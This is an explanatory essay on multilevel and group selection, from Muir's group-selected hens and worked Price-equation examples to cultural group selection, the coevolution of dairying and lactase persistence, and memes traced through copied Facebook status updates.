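Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers have usually trimmed their beaks to limit the damage. William Muir, a poultry geneticist at Purdue University, tried to breed hens that could live together with their beaks intact. He chose which birds would breed by comparing whole cages instead of single hens, so his experiment became a standard example of group selection.

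He began in 1982 with White Leghorns, a common egg-laying breed. Hens with the same father lived together, nine to a cage, and Muir kept or rejected each family as a whole according to how long its members lived and how many eggs they laid. He also kept an unselected control line with about as many breeding birds, but housed those hens one to a cage. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, gives these annual figures for the selected line:

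| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass per hen housed | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Most of the extra eggs, roughly 90 of the 146 per hen, came from hens living longer. At the second generation's laying rate, a hen that lived 348 days would have laid about 181 eggs. Most of the gain in survival came by the third generation, while the laying rate kept rising by 4% a generation.

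In the sixth generation 9.1% of the control hens died, so selected hens sharing a cage survived about as well as unselected hens housed alone. An unselected line in shared cages would have been a better comparison, because some of the fall in deaths from 68% could reflect changes in feed, light or disease over the years. Later tests partly provide that comparison. Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper with the same main title, compared the selected line with the control line and a commercial strain in cages of 12, all with intact beaks. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) reports that in the seventh generation the selected hens had significantly better plumage than either the control or the commercial hens.

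The speed of the change surprised breeders. Offspring of selected parents normally inherit only part of their parents' advantage, because some of it came from good conditions rather than genes. In the first few generations of this experiment, the offspring improved by more than the parents' whole advantage. This can happen because a hen's genes affect her cage mates' survival as well as her own. Ellen and colleagues write her total effect in a group of n birds as A_D + (n − 1)A_S, where A_D is the genetic effect on herself and A_S the effect on each companion. In a cage of nine, A_S counts eight times. Selecting whole cages acts on both effects, whereas selecting the best individuals may favor birds that do well at their companions' expense.

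In a popular version of the story, Muir also bred from the most productive hen in each cage. The biologist David Sloan Wilson tells it in Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), an interview with Muir, and says the resulting birds were so aggressive that only three of nine in one cage survived. But Muir doesn't mention such a line in his 1996 summary, and he explains in the interview that breeders can't tell which hen in a shared cage laid an egg. He and his co-workers later wrote that individual selection from the same base population had made survival worse. So individual selection probably did reduce survival, but it is doubtful that Muir selected the best hen from each cage.

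### Relatives or groups

The hens in each cage were at least half-sisters, so their shared genes could explain the result without treating the cage as a unit of selection. William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene variant that makes an animal help others at its own expense can spread if the others tend to carry it too, a process called kin selection. Hamilton's rule gives the condition as rb > c, where b is the benefit to the others and c the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring, and r is their relatedness (0.25 for half-sisters). A variant that makes a hen peck less spares her cagemates, which are more likely than average to carry it too. Craig and Muir describe the line as selected on "kin's group performance".

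Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, tested how much relatedness matters in quail, which also fight and eat one another. The researchers raised the birds 16 to a cage and used the same statistical procedure to select two lines for weight at 43 days. In one line all cage mates had the same father, and in the other no two did. The related line gained 1.30 grams per round of selection and the unrelated line 0.13, which is indistinguishable from no gain. The death rate was also lower in the related line, at 6.6% against 8.5%.

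This result is weaker support for kin selection than it looks, because the design changed both whether cage mates were related and whether selection depended on how the whole cage had done. Each bird was selected partly on its relatives' weights, which reflected the cage's performance only when those relatives lived in the same cage. The line housed with unrelated birds therefore underwent no group selection, so comparing the lines can't separate its effect from that of kinship.

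Ellen and colleagues separate the two factors by calculation. They took estimates of how crossbred hens' genes affect their own and their companions' survival, and predicted how many days of life each method of selection would add per generation:

| | Unrelated cage mates | Half-sisters | Full sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting individual hens | −8.1 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| Selecting whole groups | 10.5 | 17.5 | 24.1 |

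In the table, group selection helps at every level of relatedness, and relatedness helps under both selection methods. In purebred hens, birds with good genes for their own survival did not tend to harm others, and the two methods gave almost the same result when cage mates were unrelated (9.7 and 9.6 days). So group selection is most useful to a breeder when traits that benefit an individual harm its companions.

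Experiments with groups of unrelated animals also provide evidence for group selection. In the 1970s Michael Wade formed groups of flour beetles at random and selected whole groups for larger or smaller populations. Selection worked in both directions, but when he selected individuals for larger populations, the populations shrank. Relatedness seems to make group selection much stronger, but not to be necessary for it.

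### Cooperators in two groups

Multilevel selection analysis treats selection as acting within groups and between groups at the same time. In an invented example, one group of 100 has 80 cooperators and another group of 100 has 20. Each individual has one parent and inherits its type exactly. If p is the proportion of cooperators in a group, each non-cooperator in that group leaves 1 + 2p offspring, and each cooperator leaves 0.5 fewer because helping others reduces its own reproduction.

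| | Cooperators before | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per non-cooperator | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 of 100 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 168 of 220 (76%) |
| Group B | 20 of 100 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 18 of 130 (14%) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.86 | 1.64 | 186 of 350 (53%) |

The share of cooperators falls within both groups but rises overall, because group A, where most of them live, grows much faster than group B. The Price equation can divide this change into a loss of 4.6 percentage points from selection within groups and a gain of 7.7 points from selection between them, for a net gain of 3.1 points.

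The bottom row is also enough to calculate the change at the level of genes, without knowing that there were any groups. If one gene variant makes its bearers cooperate, each copy of it leaves 1.86 copies on average, and each copy of the alternative leaves 1.64. The population average is 1.75, so the variant's share rises from 50% to 50% × 1.86/1.75, or 53%.

Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. A cooperator lives, on average, in a group that is 68% cooperators, and a non-cooperator in one that is 32% cooperators. The difference, 0.36, is r. Each cooperator adds 0.02 offspring to each of the 100 members of its group, so b is 2, and c is 0.5. So rb − c is 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22, which is the gap between 1.86 and 1.64. The example contains no families, so relatedness here is a statistical measure of how far cooperators' benefits go to other cooperators. Having the same parents is only one reason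 they might.

The gain lasts only if cooperators keep ending up together. If the two groups never mix, cooperators reach 58% of the total after three generations and then decline towards zero, because by then nearly everyone descends from group A, where the cooperators' share is falling. If everybody mixes and forms new groups of 100 at random, the new groups will be nearly alike and the cooperators' share will start falling at once.

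Most biologists lost interest in group selection during the 1960s for this reason. Many had previously explained behaviour as good for the group or the species without asking what stopped selfish individuals from taking over. Williams argued that selection on individuals could usually explain the same facts more simply, and John Maynard Smith's models suggested that group selection needed small groups, little migration and high relatedness. Muir could arrange all three because he chose which hens lived together. A pig-breeding company also used his method, but he recalls in the 2016 interview that its new owners got rid of the group-selected pigs as "a bunch of pacifists" that lost fights when mixed with other pigs.

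### What the accounts still disagree about

Nobody disputes the 53%, but people disagree about whether selection between groups actually happens or is only a way of organizing the calculation.

The arithmetic alone can't show whether selection acts on groups. If the two types were fast and slow runners, fast runners might leave two offspring and slow runners one, whichever group they were in. With 80 fast runners in one group of 100 and 20 in the other, the groups would leave 180 and 120 offspring. The Price equation would attribute 36% of the fast runners' gain to selection between groups, although an individual's group had no effect on how many offspring it left. In the cooperators' case, the group does matter, since the same individual would leave 1.2 more offspring in group A than in group B.

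A statistical method called contextual analysis can distinguish these cases. It separately estimates how an individual's success depends on its own trait and on the make-up of its group. These effects are +1 and 0 for the runners, and −0.5 and +2 for the cooperators. A gene-centred biologist can accept both results and reply that the other group members are part of a gene's environment, as Sterelny and Kitcher said of the partner copy in sickle-cell disease. But as with the two sickle-cell copies, it matters more whether the members succeed or fail together. Muir's hens did, because he bred from the whole cage or from none of it, so the cage was an interactor in much the same way as an animal is. In the two invented groups, members succeed or fail separately, so the group is better described as a context that affects them.

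*Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura 2026) draws a similar line between models in which groups are contexts for individual success and models in which the groups themselves persist, split or die out. It reviews 94 studies of group selection and related models. Of the 68 that discuss whether the kin and group accounts are equivalent, 12 accept the equivalence without qualification, three reject it, and 53 hold that it depends on the case or that the mathematics matches but the explanations differ. One author did all the coding, so the exact counts are open to question, but outright rejection is evidently rare. Most of the studies that the reviewers could classify were about what the interactor is, and none was mainly about who benefits. This fits Godfrey-Smith's suspicion that there is no further fact about ultimate beneficiaries.

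Evidence from wild animals is scarcer. Philson, Martin and Blumstein (2025), in *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild*, applied contextual analysis to 19 years of records on yellow-bellied marmots, large ground squirrels that live in colonies in Colorado. They mapped friendly contacts such as grooming and play among 723 animals in 172 groups. Adult females with fewer social partners reproduced more successfully. Adult females and yearling males were more likely to survive hibernation if their group's network was hard to break into separate parts. Selection on group structure was at least as strong as selection on individual behaviour, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

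These are correlations, and the researchers tested eight social measures against several outcomes, so some of the results may be due to chance. Marmot groups also consist mostly of kin. The results make it plausible that a marmot's survival depends on the kind of group it lives in, but they don't show that groups with robust networks produce more groups like themselves.

### Groups that differ in norms

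Human groups differ in their genes and also in their norms and institutions, which people learn from one another. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd, Joseph Henrich and others argue that competition between groups explains why humans cooperate on a large scale with non-relatives. They call this process cultural group selection.

Richerson and Boyd's argument works only if groups stay different from one another. According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, they explain these lasting differences by conformity, in which people adopt whatever is most common around them, and by punishment of those who break norms. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, notes that social learning with rewards and punishment can stabilize any behaviour, cooperative or not. Neighbouring groups can therefore settle into different norms, each stable once most people follow it.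 Groups whose norms help them cooperate may then outlast or displace the others.

If punishment reduced non-cooperators' offspring in group A by more than 0.5, cooperators' share of the group would no longer fall. But punishers also give something up, so people may leave punishing to others. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had groups of ten students play a game in which members could contribute to a common good or hold back. Players could send messages and pay to punish those who held back, and punishment worked better when more of them joined in. Each group left written advice for the next or, in a second experiment, passed on some of its members. Coordinated punishment developed over successive groups. This is good evidence that such a norm can build up through teaching, but the experiments tracked change along a chain of groups and did not test whether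 some groups displace others.

The r of 0.36 in the two-group example is also the share of all variation in cooperation that lies between the groups rather than within them. In 2009, Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated the between-group share of variation for neighbouring countries at about 8% for answers to the World Values Survey and about 0.5% for genes. If we use these figures as r in Hamilton's rule, cooperation spreads when its benefit to the group is more than about 12 times its cost in the cultural case and 200 times in the genetic case. The comparison is rough, since survey answers aren't acts of cooperation, but it explains why somebody might reject genetic group selection in humans and still accept the cultural kind.

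*Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* sets a stricter condition, that culture must vary more between groups than within them. Few norms would meet it if 8% is typical. The condition seems too strict, because cooperators gained in the two-group example even though 64% of the variation lay within groups. The paper's point about migration is a more serious objection, because it makes cultural group selection depend on how readily newcomers conform. Migrants who keep their old norms reduce the differences between groups, while those who adopt local norms preserve those differences even as the groups' genes mix.

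*The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* describes a field study by Handley and Mathew, who found that herding peoples in north-west Kenya cooperated more across group boundaries when the two groups were culturally similar. The theory predicts this, since groups with the same norms have no cultural difference for selection to act on. But cooperation could also explain the similarity, because groups that trade and intermarry may become more alike.

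There is also some doubt about what "selection" refers to when a norm spreads because neighbours copy a successful group. No group dies or founds another in that case. Instead, people compare groups and copy the successful one's norm. This still fits Hull's scheme, with norms as replicators (if people copy them closely enough) and groups as interactors, but it is very different from choosing hens by the cage.

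### Human groups as evolutionary individuals

Some groups have become so integrated that biologists treat them as individuals. A body is a group of cells, most of which have no descendants outside it, and most workers in an ant colony leave reproduction to the queen. Biologists call such a change an evolutionary transition in individuality, one kind of major evolutionary transition. In *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution* (*BioScience*, 2025), Waring and Wood argue that humans are going through one, because culture is replacing genes as the main channel of inheritance. They say groups can become individuals only if useful information accumulates at the group level and selection between groups overwhelms opposing selection within them.

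Part of their argument is about speed and uses a standard breeders' formula, in which a trait changes at the rate h²S/G, where h² is the inherited share of its variation, S the strength of selection and G the time between generations. A human generation takes decades, but a person can learn something and pass it on within seconds, so culture probably often adapts faster than genes do. This speed doesn't favour groups over individuals, because a fast-spreading habit might benefit only the person who has it.

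Their argument about groups relies on examples such as farming. Early farmers were less healthy than the foragers before them, yet agricultural states spread over most of the world, apparently because organized groups were powerful. But less healthy people can still have higher fitness. If farmers raised more children than foragers did, farming could have spread through the advantage it gave to families, without any selection between states.

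Waring and Wood also propose ways to measure the transition. One index is culture's share of the variation in people's traits that culture and genes together explain. Another is the share of variation in individual fitness that lies between groups. According to Nautilus, they think survival now depends more on hospitals, schools and public health than on a person's own intelligence or genes, which would raise the second index.

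A high score on that index would be weak evidence of a transition. The fast and slow runners score 36%, although their groups have no effect on anyone. The cooperators score 84%, but their groups are nothing like organisms, since the members compete with one another and reproduce separately. To conclude that a new kind of individual had evolved, one would also need to know why the groups differ and whether new groups inherit the differences from old ones.

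Other biologists had already doubted that humans could complete such a transition. Stephen Stearns thought it might have stalled, because migration makes groups genetically alike and trade makes them depend on one another. Eörs Szathmáry wrote that human "group structure is too transitory to allow for a major transition" in purely biological terms. Waring and Wood answer that cultural groups can stay distinct and compete even while their members' genes mix. This is a good reply to the objection about genes, but it doesn't address Selin Kesebir's observation that human groups are fluid and people identify with several at once. A liver cell belongs to one body for life, while a person may belong to a nation, a church and a company with conflicting norms, and can leave any of them.

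## Dairying and milk digestion: culture as a second system of inheritance

Young mammals digest milk with lactase, an enzyme that splits the milk sugar lactose into two simpler sugars. Most mammals make far less of it after weaning, and so do most people. *Unlocking Ethiopia's genomic landscape and its global significance* (2026) reports that nearly 35% of people keep making it as adults. This trait, lactase persistence, is common mainly in populations with a long history of dairying. People learn dairying from one another rather than inheriting it through DNA, so a learned practice seems to have changed which gene variants were useful. Biologists call this interaction gene–culture coevolution.

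### Milk first, the gene variant much later

In Europeans the trait depends on a single letter of DNA, 13,910 letters before the start of the lactase gene. Most people in the world have a C there, but one copy with a T is enough to keep the gene active in adults. *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (Kerdoncuff, Marohn and colleagues, 2025) lists several other changes close to this site that have the same effect in African and Middle Eastern herding groups. The main European and African variants arose independently, and each became common among people who kept dairy animals, so milk probably had something to do with their spread.

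The traditional explanation is a feedback loop. People who could digest milk were better fed, so their genetic variant spread. The population then relied more on milk, which favoured the variant even more. If this explanation is right, milk use should start low and increase as the variant becomes more common.

Archaeologists can check this because fat soaks into pottery and survives there for thousands of years. Milk fat differs from the body fat of the same animals in the carbon isotopes of its two main fatty acids. *Dating the emergence of dairying by the first farmers of Central Europe* (2022) applied radiocarbon dating to the milk residues themselves, and found that dairying arrived with the earliest farming settlers in the regions it studied. *From bowls to pots* (2024) likewise places the start of milking just after people first domesticated the animals. DNA from ancient skeletons gives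 the other half of the sequence:

| Approximate date | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 9th to 8th millennium BC | Ages of slaughtered sheep and goats in south-west Asia suggest milking |
| 7th millennium BC | Milk fat in pots from north-west Anatolia |
| 6th millennium BC | Milk fat in the pots of Central Europe's first farmers |
| 4700–4600 BC | Earliest known person with the T variant |
| 2000 BC | T reaches appreciable frequencies in Europe |
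| 1200 BC | Lactase persistence at 7.1% among men who died in a battle at Tollense, northern Germany |

The last figure comes from *Low Prevalence of Lactase Persistence in Bronze Age Europe* (2020). It is based on only 14 men, but it is far below today's level in the region. Europeans had used milk for thousands of years before most of them could digest it well as adults.

### Famine and disease

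Evershed, Davey Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, tested whether how much milk people used explains the variant's spread. They compiled 6,899 animal-fat residues from 554 sites, covering 7000 BC to AD 1500, and the genotypes of 1,786 prehistoric people from Europe and Asia. Milk use was widespread from the start of farming, then rose and fell differently in each region. It stayed lower in Central Europe than in most of the continent.

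The researchers modelled how common T would have become if the strength of selection had varied with the share of pots containing milk fat at each time and place. This model fitted the DNA no better than one in which selection was constant across times and places. In simulations, the method could detect a link between milk use and selection when there was one, even with moderately noisy data.

They also looked at about 337,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Of those without the T variant, 91.9% used cow's milk, compared with 93.3% of those with two copies. People with the variant drank only slightly more milk on the day before the survey. They did not live longer or have more children, so whatever made T so valuable in prehistory has little effect on well-fed people in modern Britain.

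Evershed and colleagues propose that adults without T drank milk anyway and usually suffered no more than discomfort. In a famine, however, people would have consumed whatever was left, including fresh milk, and diarrhoea can kill someone who is severely malnourished. Even in ordinary years, infections that cause fluid loss would have made diarrhoea more dangerous, especially in crowded settlements with animals nearby.

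To test this, they used more than 110,000 radiocarbon dates to estimate changes in population size and settlement density. They treated population fluctuations as a stand-in for famine and settlement density as a stand-in for disease. The DNA data were 689 times more probable if selection followed population fluctuations than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed settlement density.

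These ratios are less decisive than they appear, because they compare each model with constant selection, which is unlikely to be exactly true. A model based on sunlight also beat constant selection. The stand-ins are indirect too, since the number of dated sites can fall for reasons other than hunger. The negative result about milk seems more reliable, but pots absorb fat from cheese, butter and yoghurt as well as from fresh milk, as *The impact of farming on prehistoric culinary practices throughout Northern Europe* (2023) notes, and fermentation removes some of the lactose. People in a region where many pots have traces of milk fat may therefore not have consumed much lactose.

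The famine proposal does explain how strong selection could leave so little trace today. Suppose, with invented numbers, that T has no advantage over C in nine generations out of ten, but during a famine in the tenth, each copy of T leaves 1.2 times as many copies as each copy of C. Over the ten generations, this has the same effect as a steady advantage of about 1.8% a generation. Someone who studied any of the nine ordinary generations would find no advantage.

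### Later evidence

Irving-Pease, Refoyo-Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, estimated almost exactly this average advantage, 1.94%, and found that T began to spread about 6,000 years ago. The Tollense study had estimated 6%. If each copy of T leaves 1 + s copies for every one that C leaves, the ratio of T to C grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. With an advantage of 1.94%, T would then take about 239 generations to rise from 1% to 50%, or 6,700 years if a generation is 28 years. With an advantage of 6%, it would take about 79 generations, or 2,200 years. This calculation ignores that one copy of T is enough, which would change the shape of the curve. Evershed and colleagues' estimate for the British Isles alone runs from 1% to 6.3%, so the two figures may partly reflect different places and periods.

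Irving-Pease and colleagues also found that other variants near the lactase gene started to spread much earlier than T, one of them about 12,000 years ago, before anyone kept dairy animals. That variant affects how the body uses energy, and some researchers think it helped people survive famines. In Britain today it nearly always occurs together with T. The apparent link between T and famine might therefore come partly from the older variant, in which case T would have spread partly because the two were inherited together.

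The neighbour is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because T has the stronger signal of selection and the African variants arose separately. But the result weakens the specific case for famine more than the general case for milk.

Researchers also disagree about the role of migration. Herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea spread into Europe about 5,000 years ago, and Kerdoncuff and colleagues say that they brought T to Europeans. The Tollense study describes this migration as an unlikely cause of the variant's surge, because lactase persistence was rare on the steppe too. Both could be right, since migrants can bring a rare variant that selection later makes common.

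In South Asia, which produces more dairy than any other region, migration seems to account for nearly all of T's spread. Kerdoncuff and colleagues examined about 8,000 genomes from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh and found that T's frequency is above 25% in the north and below 5% in the south. The share of steppe ancestry predicts T's frequency almost perfectly, without assuming any selection. The exceptions are the only two herding groups in the sample, the Toda of southern India and the Gujjar of Pakistan, in which T reaches 61% and 67.5%. Both have more steppe ancestry around the lactase gene than in the rest of their genomes, as expected if selection had favoured that stretch in particular.

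Dairying alone is evidently not enough to make the variant for lactose tolerance spread. People on the Mongolian steppe consume a lot of milk, although lactose tolerance has never been common there (Callaway, 2022, *How Humans' Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*). Fermentation and gut bacteria may be part of the reason, but nobody has a full explanation.

### Two systems of inheritance

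Milk drinking passes from one generation to the next, but by different rules than genes do. A model with genes alone can treat milk as part of the environment, like the climate, but it leaves out this transmission. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman modeled cultural transmission mathematically in a 1981 book, and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed their own models in 1985. This approach became known as dual-inheritance theory. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* (Houkes 2012) describes the theory as having two related mechanisms of inheritance. One copies genes, and the other transmits cultural traits between people who may or may not be relatives.

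Richerson and Boyd define culture as information that people acquire from others through teaching, imitation and other social learning, and that can affect their behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) explains that models of cultural evolution need not assume that culture works like genes. Learners, like Nettle's singers, can draw on several people at once, and conformist learning may keep a practice common despite learners' mistakes.

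Culture affects how fast T spreads by changing how many people drink milk. Suppose T gives milk drinkers an advantage of 5% a generation and does nothing for anyone else, and that people with and without T are equally likely to drink milk. If everyone drinks it, T goes from 1% to 50% in about 94 generations, or 2,600 years. If only a fifth of people do, T's average advantage is 1% and the same rise takes about 462 generations, or 12,900 years, which is longer than dairying has existed. If neighbours teach one another, the share of milk drinkers can go from a fifth to everyone within a lifetime, without any change in genes. Predicting what happens to T therefore requires knowing how the habit spreads and whether it lasts.

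In Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza's 1989 model, the spread of the digestion variant depended on how reliably milk drinkers passed the habit on to their children. The variant became common within about 300 generations if those children were very likely to drink milk themselves, but it needed implausibly strong selection to spread if many of them gave it up.

Evershed and colleagues' results suggest that such models also need a third variable, the danger of drinking milk without T. Once nearly everyone drinks some milk, a bad harvest may affect selection more than a small increase in milk drinking. Milk drinking is therefore a precondition for selection, but the strength of selection depends largely on other factors.

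### Three different claims

People who say that "culture evolves" may mean that culture alters selection on genes, that culture is inherited, or that cultural variants are selected. The milk case supports some of these claims better than others, though it is often treated as evidence for all three.

Dairying supports the first claim well. Gene variants for digesting milk in adulthood are of little use where adults have no milk, and separate variants spread in separate herding populations. Potato farming in the Andes is probably another case. Berdugo (2026), in *Thanks to natural selection, Indigenous Andeans may digest potatoes better than anyone*, reports that people there evolved extra copies of a gene for digesting starch after they domesticated the potato about 10,000 years ago.

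Culture may also have affected human evolution through much more than diet. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, searched the DNA of 15,836 ancient people and found 479 places in the genome, including the region of the lactase gene, where selection had consistently made a variant more or less common. Selection on traits related to immunity and metabolism was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming. The researchers suggest new diets, larger populations and closer contact with animals as reasons, all of which would result from how people had learned to live. They can't distinguish between these reasons with their data, and they attribute only about 2% of all changes in variant frequencies to this kind of selection.

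The second claim also has good evidence. Milk use continued in western France and the British Isles from its first appearance to the Middle Ages, and every generation had to learn to manage herds and process milk. The first farmers brought these skills with them, so their descendants didn't have to reinvent dairying. We can't tell from the pots who learned from whom. Children may have learned from anyone in the village who was good at dairying, or from their parents, in which case the skills would have passed down family lines much as genes do.

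For the third claim to hold, two practices would also have to compete, and one would have to spread because of its own properties. In southern Britain, milk use was high as soon as farming began, probably because dairy farmers had moved there from the continent. If so, dairying spread there through migration. If dairy farmers also raised more children than other people, that would be natural selection among people who differed in what they had learned, not the spread of a practice through adoption by others.

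Cultural selection could well have happened within dairying. If villagers noticed that yoghurt upset fewer stomachs than fresh milk and switched to it, one variant of a practice would have replaced another because of its effects. The switch would also have weakened selection for T, so cultural selection can slow genetic change as well as cause it. This is plausible for places like Mongolia, but the evidence on lactase doesn't show whether it happened.

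Dual-inheritance theorists may not need the third claim. The philosopher Tim Lewens argues that their work consists mostly of "population thinking", or explaining a population-wide pattern by how varied individuals behave and interact. Houkes illustrates the difference with the S-shaped curve that the adoption of a new technology usually follows. A standard model produces this curve from a few innovators and many imitators, without generations of products or differences in fitness. T's frequency in ancient Europe also follows an S-shaped curve, which biologists do attribute to selection. We therefore can't tell from the curve alone whether selection produced it, just as we couldn't from the trend in Nettle's songs.

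Houkes nevertheless thinks Lewens's reading is too modest. He argues that the theorists' explanations of how skills and tools improve over many generations can be read as involving two selection processes, one on the genetically inherited ability to learn and another on the cultural items that people learn. He presents this as a project that needs further modelling. Dual-inheritance theory is therefore compatible with cultural selection, but one can accept everything it says about milk and still doubt that cultural selection is common.

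### Is a theory of genes too narrow?

Some biologists conclude from cases like dairying that evolutionary theory is too centred on genes. John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman argue for the importance of niche construction, the process by which organisms change the environment that then selects among them. A beaver's dam creates a pond, and later beavers inherit the pond as well as their parents' genes. Similarly, the first dairy farmers left their descendants herds and pastures. Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman regard niche construction as an evolutionary process alongside natural selection, because it gives selection a direction.

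Developmental systems theory goes further. Susan Oyama argued in 1985 that genes have no special status as the instructions for building an organism, since development also depends on many other resources that reliably recur in each generation. Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray later proposed that the unit of evolution is the whole life cycle, together with all the resources that reproduce it. On this view, a herder's ability to live on milk depends on both an inherited stretch of DNA and an inherited herd, and calling one the cause and the other the background is arbitrary.

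In 2015, Laland and others set out what they call the extended evolutionary synthesis, which combines several such ideas. Niche construction and inheritance outside the genes are central to it. It also emphasizes that one genotype can develop differently in different conditions (plasticity) and that development produces some variants more readily than others.

Dawkins had an answer to part of this before most of it was written. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), he argued that a gene's effects can extend beyond the organism's body. If beavers with one gene variant build better dams than beavers with another, and better dams help that variant spread, then the dam is as much an effect of the gene as the beaver's teeth are. On this view, when organisms reshape their environment, the process is still ordinary selection among genes, some of whose effects are outside the body.

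Dams can be extended phenotypes, but dairying can't. For Dawkins, something counts as an extended phenotype only if differences in it depend on differences in genes, and if it affects how well those genes spread. In 2004 he denied that a building is part of its architect's extended phenotype, because the building doesn't help any gene for better buildings to spread. T hardly affects whether British people use milk, and Europeans were dairying long before T was common. Dairying therefore isn't an effect of the variant it favoured.

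A reply that fits the milk case better came in a 2014 exchange in *Nature*, where Gregory Wray, Hopi Hoekstra and colleagues wrote that evolutionary biologists already study all the processes Laland's side wanted to add, and that the prominence of each should depend on the evidence for it. Population genetics has always allowed for changing environments, and it can include changes that organisms cause. For example, Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza's model of milk drinking is a conventional genetic model with an added rule for how the habit is passed on. In that model, T still spreads by leaving more copies than C.

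This seems right about selection, and the milk case does little to weaken the gene-centred view. But the extra rule explains a lot. A biologist who knew everything about the lactase gene and nothing about herding couldn't explain why T spread among the Toda and stayed rare among their neighbours. Milk is part of the environment, but this part has its own history of transmission, which somebody has to study.

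An adult who thrives on milk needs both the gene and the herd, as developmental systems theory says, but that doesn't mean the two play the same part in evolution. Among milk drinkers in one village, the T allele accounts for who can digest lactose and who can't. It passes intact from parent to child, while a dairying tradition comes from many people at once and may change within a lifetime. Because genes and traditions are inherited so differently, dual-inheritance theory needs a separate set of rules for each.

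Researchers agree less on whether the extended synthesis predicts anything that the existing theory doesn't. Its supporters expect changes in behaviour or development often to precede genetic change in adaptation. Milk fits that pattern very well, since dairying began thousands of years before T spread. But conventional theory also predicts that a variant for digesting milk in adulthood will spread only after adults have milk to drink, so this case doesn't favour either theory.

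## Posts copied on Facebook: the case for memes as replicators

Richard Dawkins proposed the meme in the last chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, where he wrote that "a new kind of replicator" had appeared in human culture. His examples were tunes, ideas, catch-phrases, clothes fashions, and ways of making pots or building arches, which he thought spread from brain to brain by imitation. He noticed that people often seem to alter and blend what they learn, but suggested that this might be an illusion.

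Dawkins later played down how much he had meant by this. In *The Extended Phenotype* he wrote that the idea's main value might be in helping people think clearly about genetic selection, and that he didn't know enough about human culture to contribute much to its study. In 1999 he recalled that he had wanted to make the selfish gene seem less important by showing that genes aren't the only possible replicators, which takes only one convincing example from outside biology.

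Others made more ambitious claims about memes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in the 1990s that a human mind is largely a collection of memes. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, in *The Meme Machine* (1999), held that once our ancestors could imitate one another, memes began to influence genetic evolution. She used memes to explain both language and the sense of self, and has since extended the argument to machines that copy information.

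### Spreading without helping anyone

The distinctive claim of memetics, the study of memes, is that a meme can spread because it is good at spreading, whether or not it helps the people who carry it. In *Let the meme be (a meme)*, Gil-White (2008) quotes Dawkins's description of such a meme as "advantageous to itself". A chain letter that threatens readers with bad luck unless they copy it may spread while wasting their time, just as the t haplotype spreads among mice while killing some of their embryos.

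Part of this claim doesn't depend on memes. Sober points out in *Sociobiology and the Extension of Evolutionary Theory* that we can measure a cultural trait's success by how many babies its carriers have, or by how many "students" they have, meaning people who pick up the trait from them. A trait can spread by gaining students even when its carriers have fewer babies. His example, from Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's 1981 book, is that Italian families shrank from about five children to about two at a time when women could have raised more.

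A woman with two children has one daughter on average, and a woman with five has 2.5. Suppose that 10% of women prefer small families and have two children, the rest have five, and all the children survive. If daughters learned the preference for small families only from their mothers, the share of women who hold it would fall to about 4% in one generation. The share would hold steady if 6% of the daughters from large families took up the preference from somebody else, and it would grow if more of them did.

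The example shows that a trait can spread even though its carriers have fewer children. It doesn't show that a trait can spread while making its carriers worse off, because small families may well have made these women's lives easier. Dual-inheritance theorists can also explain the example without assuming that the preference is a replicator. Support for memetics in particular requires an example of something that people copy closely, that forms lineages, and that succeeds because of its own properties.

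### Thirty months of status updates

In *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (2014), Adamic, Lento and colleagues looked for all this in text that Facebook users had copied from one another. Facebook then had no button for sharing a friend's post unchanged, so anyone who wanted to repeat a status update had to copy and paste the text, which made it easy to alter. Many updates asked readers to copy and paste them.

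Adamic and colleagues used anonymized updates from April 2009 to October 2011. They searched for English copying instructions such as "copy", "paste" and "repost", and grouped together updates that shared enough four-word sequences. This gave them 4,087 families of posts, each with at least one version that users had posted 100 times or more. The families contained over 460 million posts. They call each family a meme and each distinct wording a variant.

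To trace descent, the researchers compared each user's post with earlier posts in the same family by the user's friends. They treated the post with the closest wording as the parent and used the time between posts to break ties. If no friend had already posted the same wording, they counted the new post as a mutation. A family's mutation rate is the share of its copies that are mutations.

One family of posts began with the message that "no one should die because they cannot afford health care" and a request to keep it as your status for the rest of the day. Users posted the most common version more than 470,000 times. Another 60,000 posts added "thinks that" at the start, so that the sentence would continue from the user's name. Some people changed "the rest of the day" to "the next 24 hours", and later copies of their posts kept the change. Across many families, the wording drifted further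 from the original as the chain of copies got longer.

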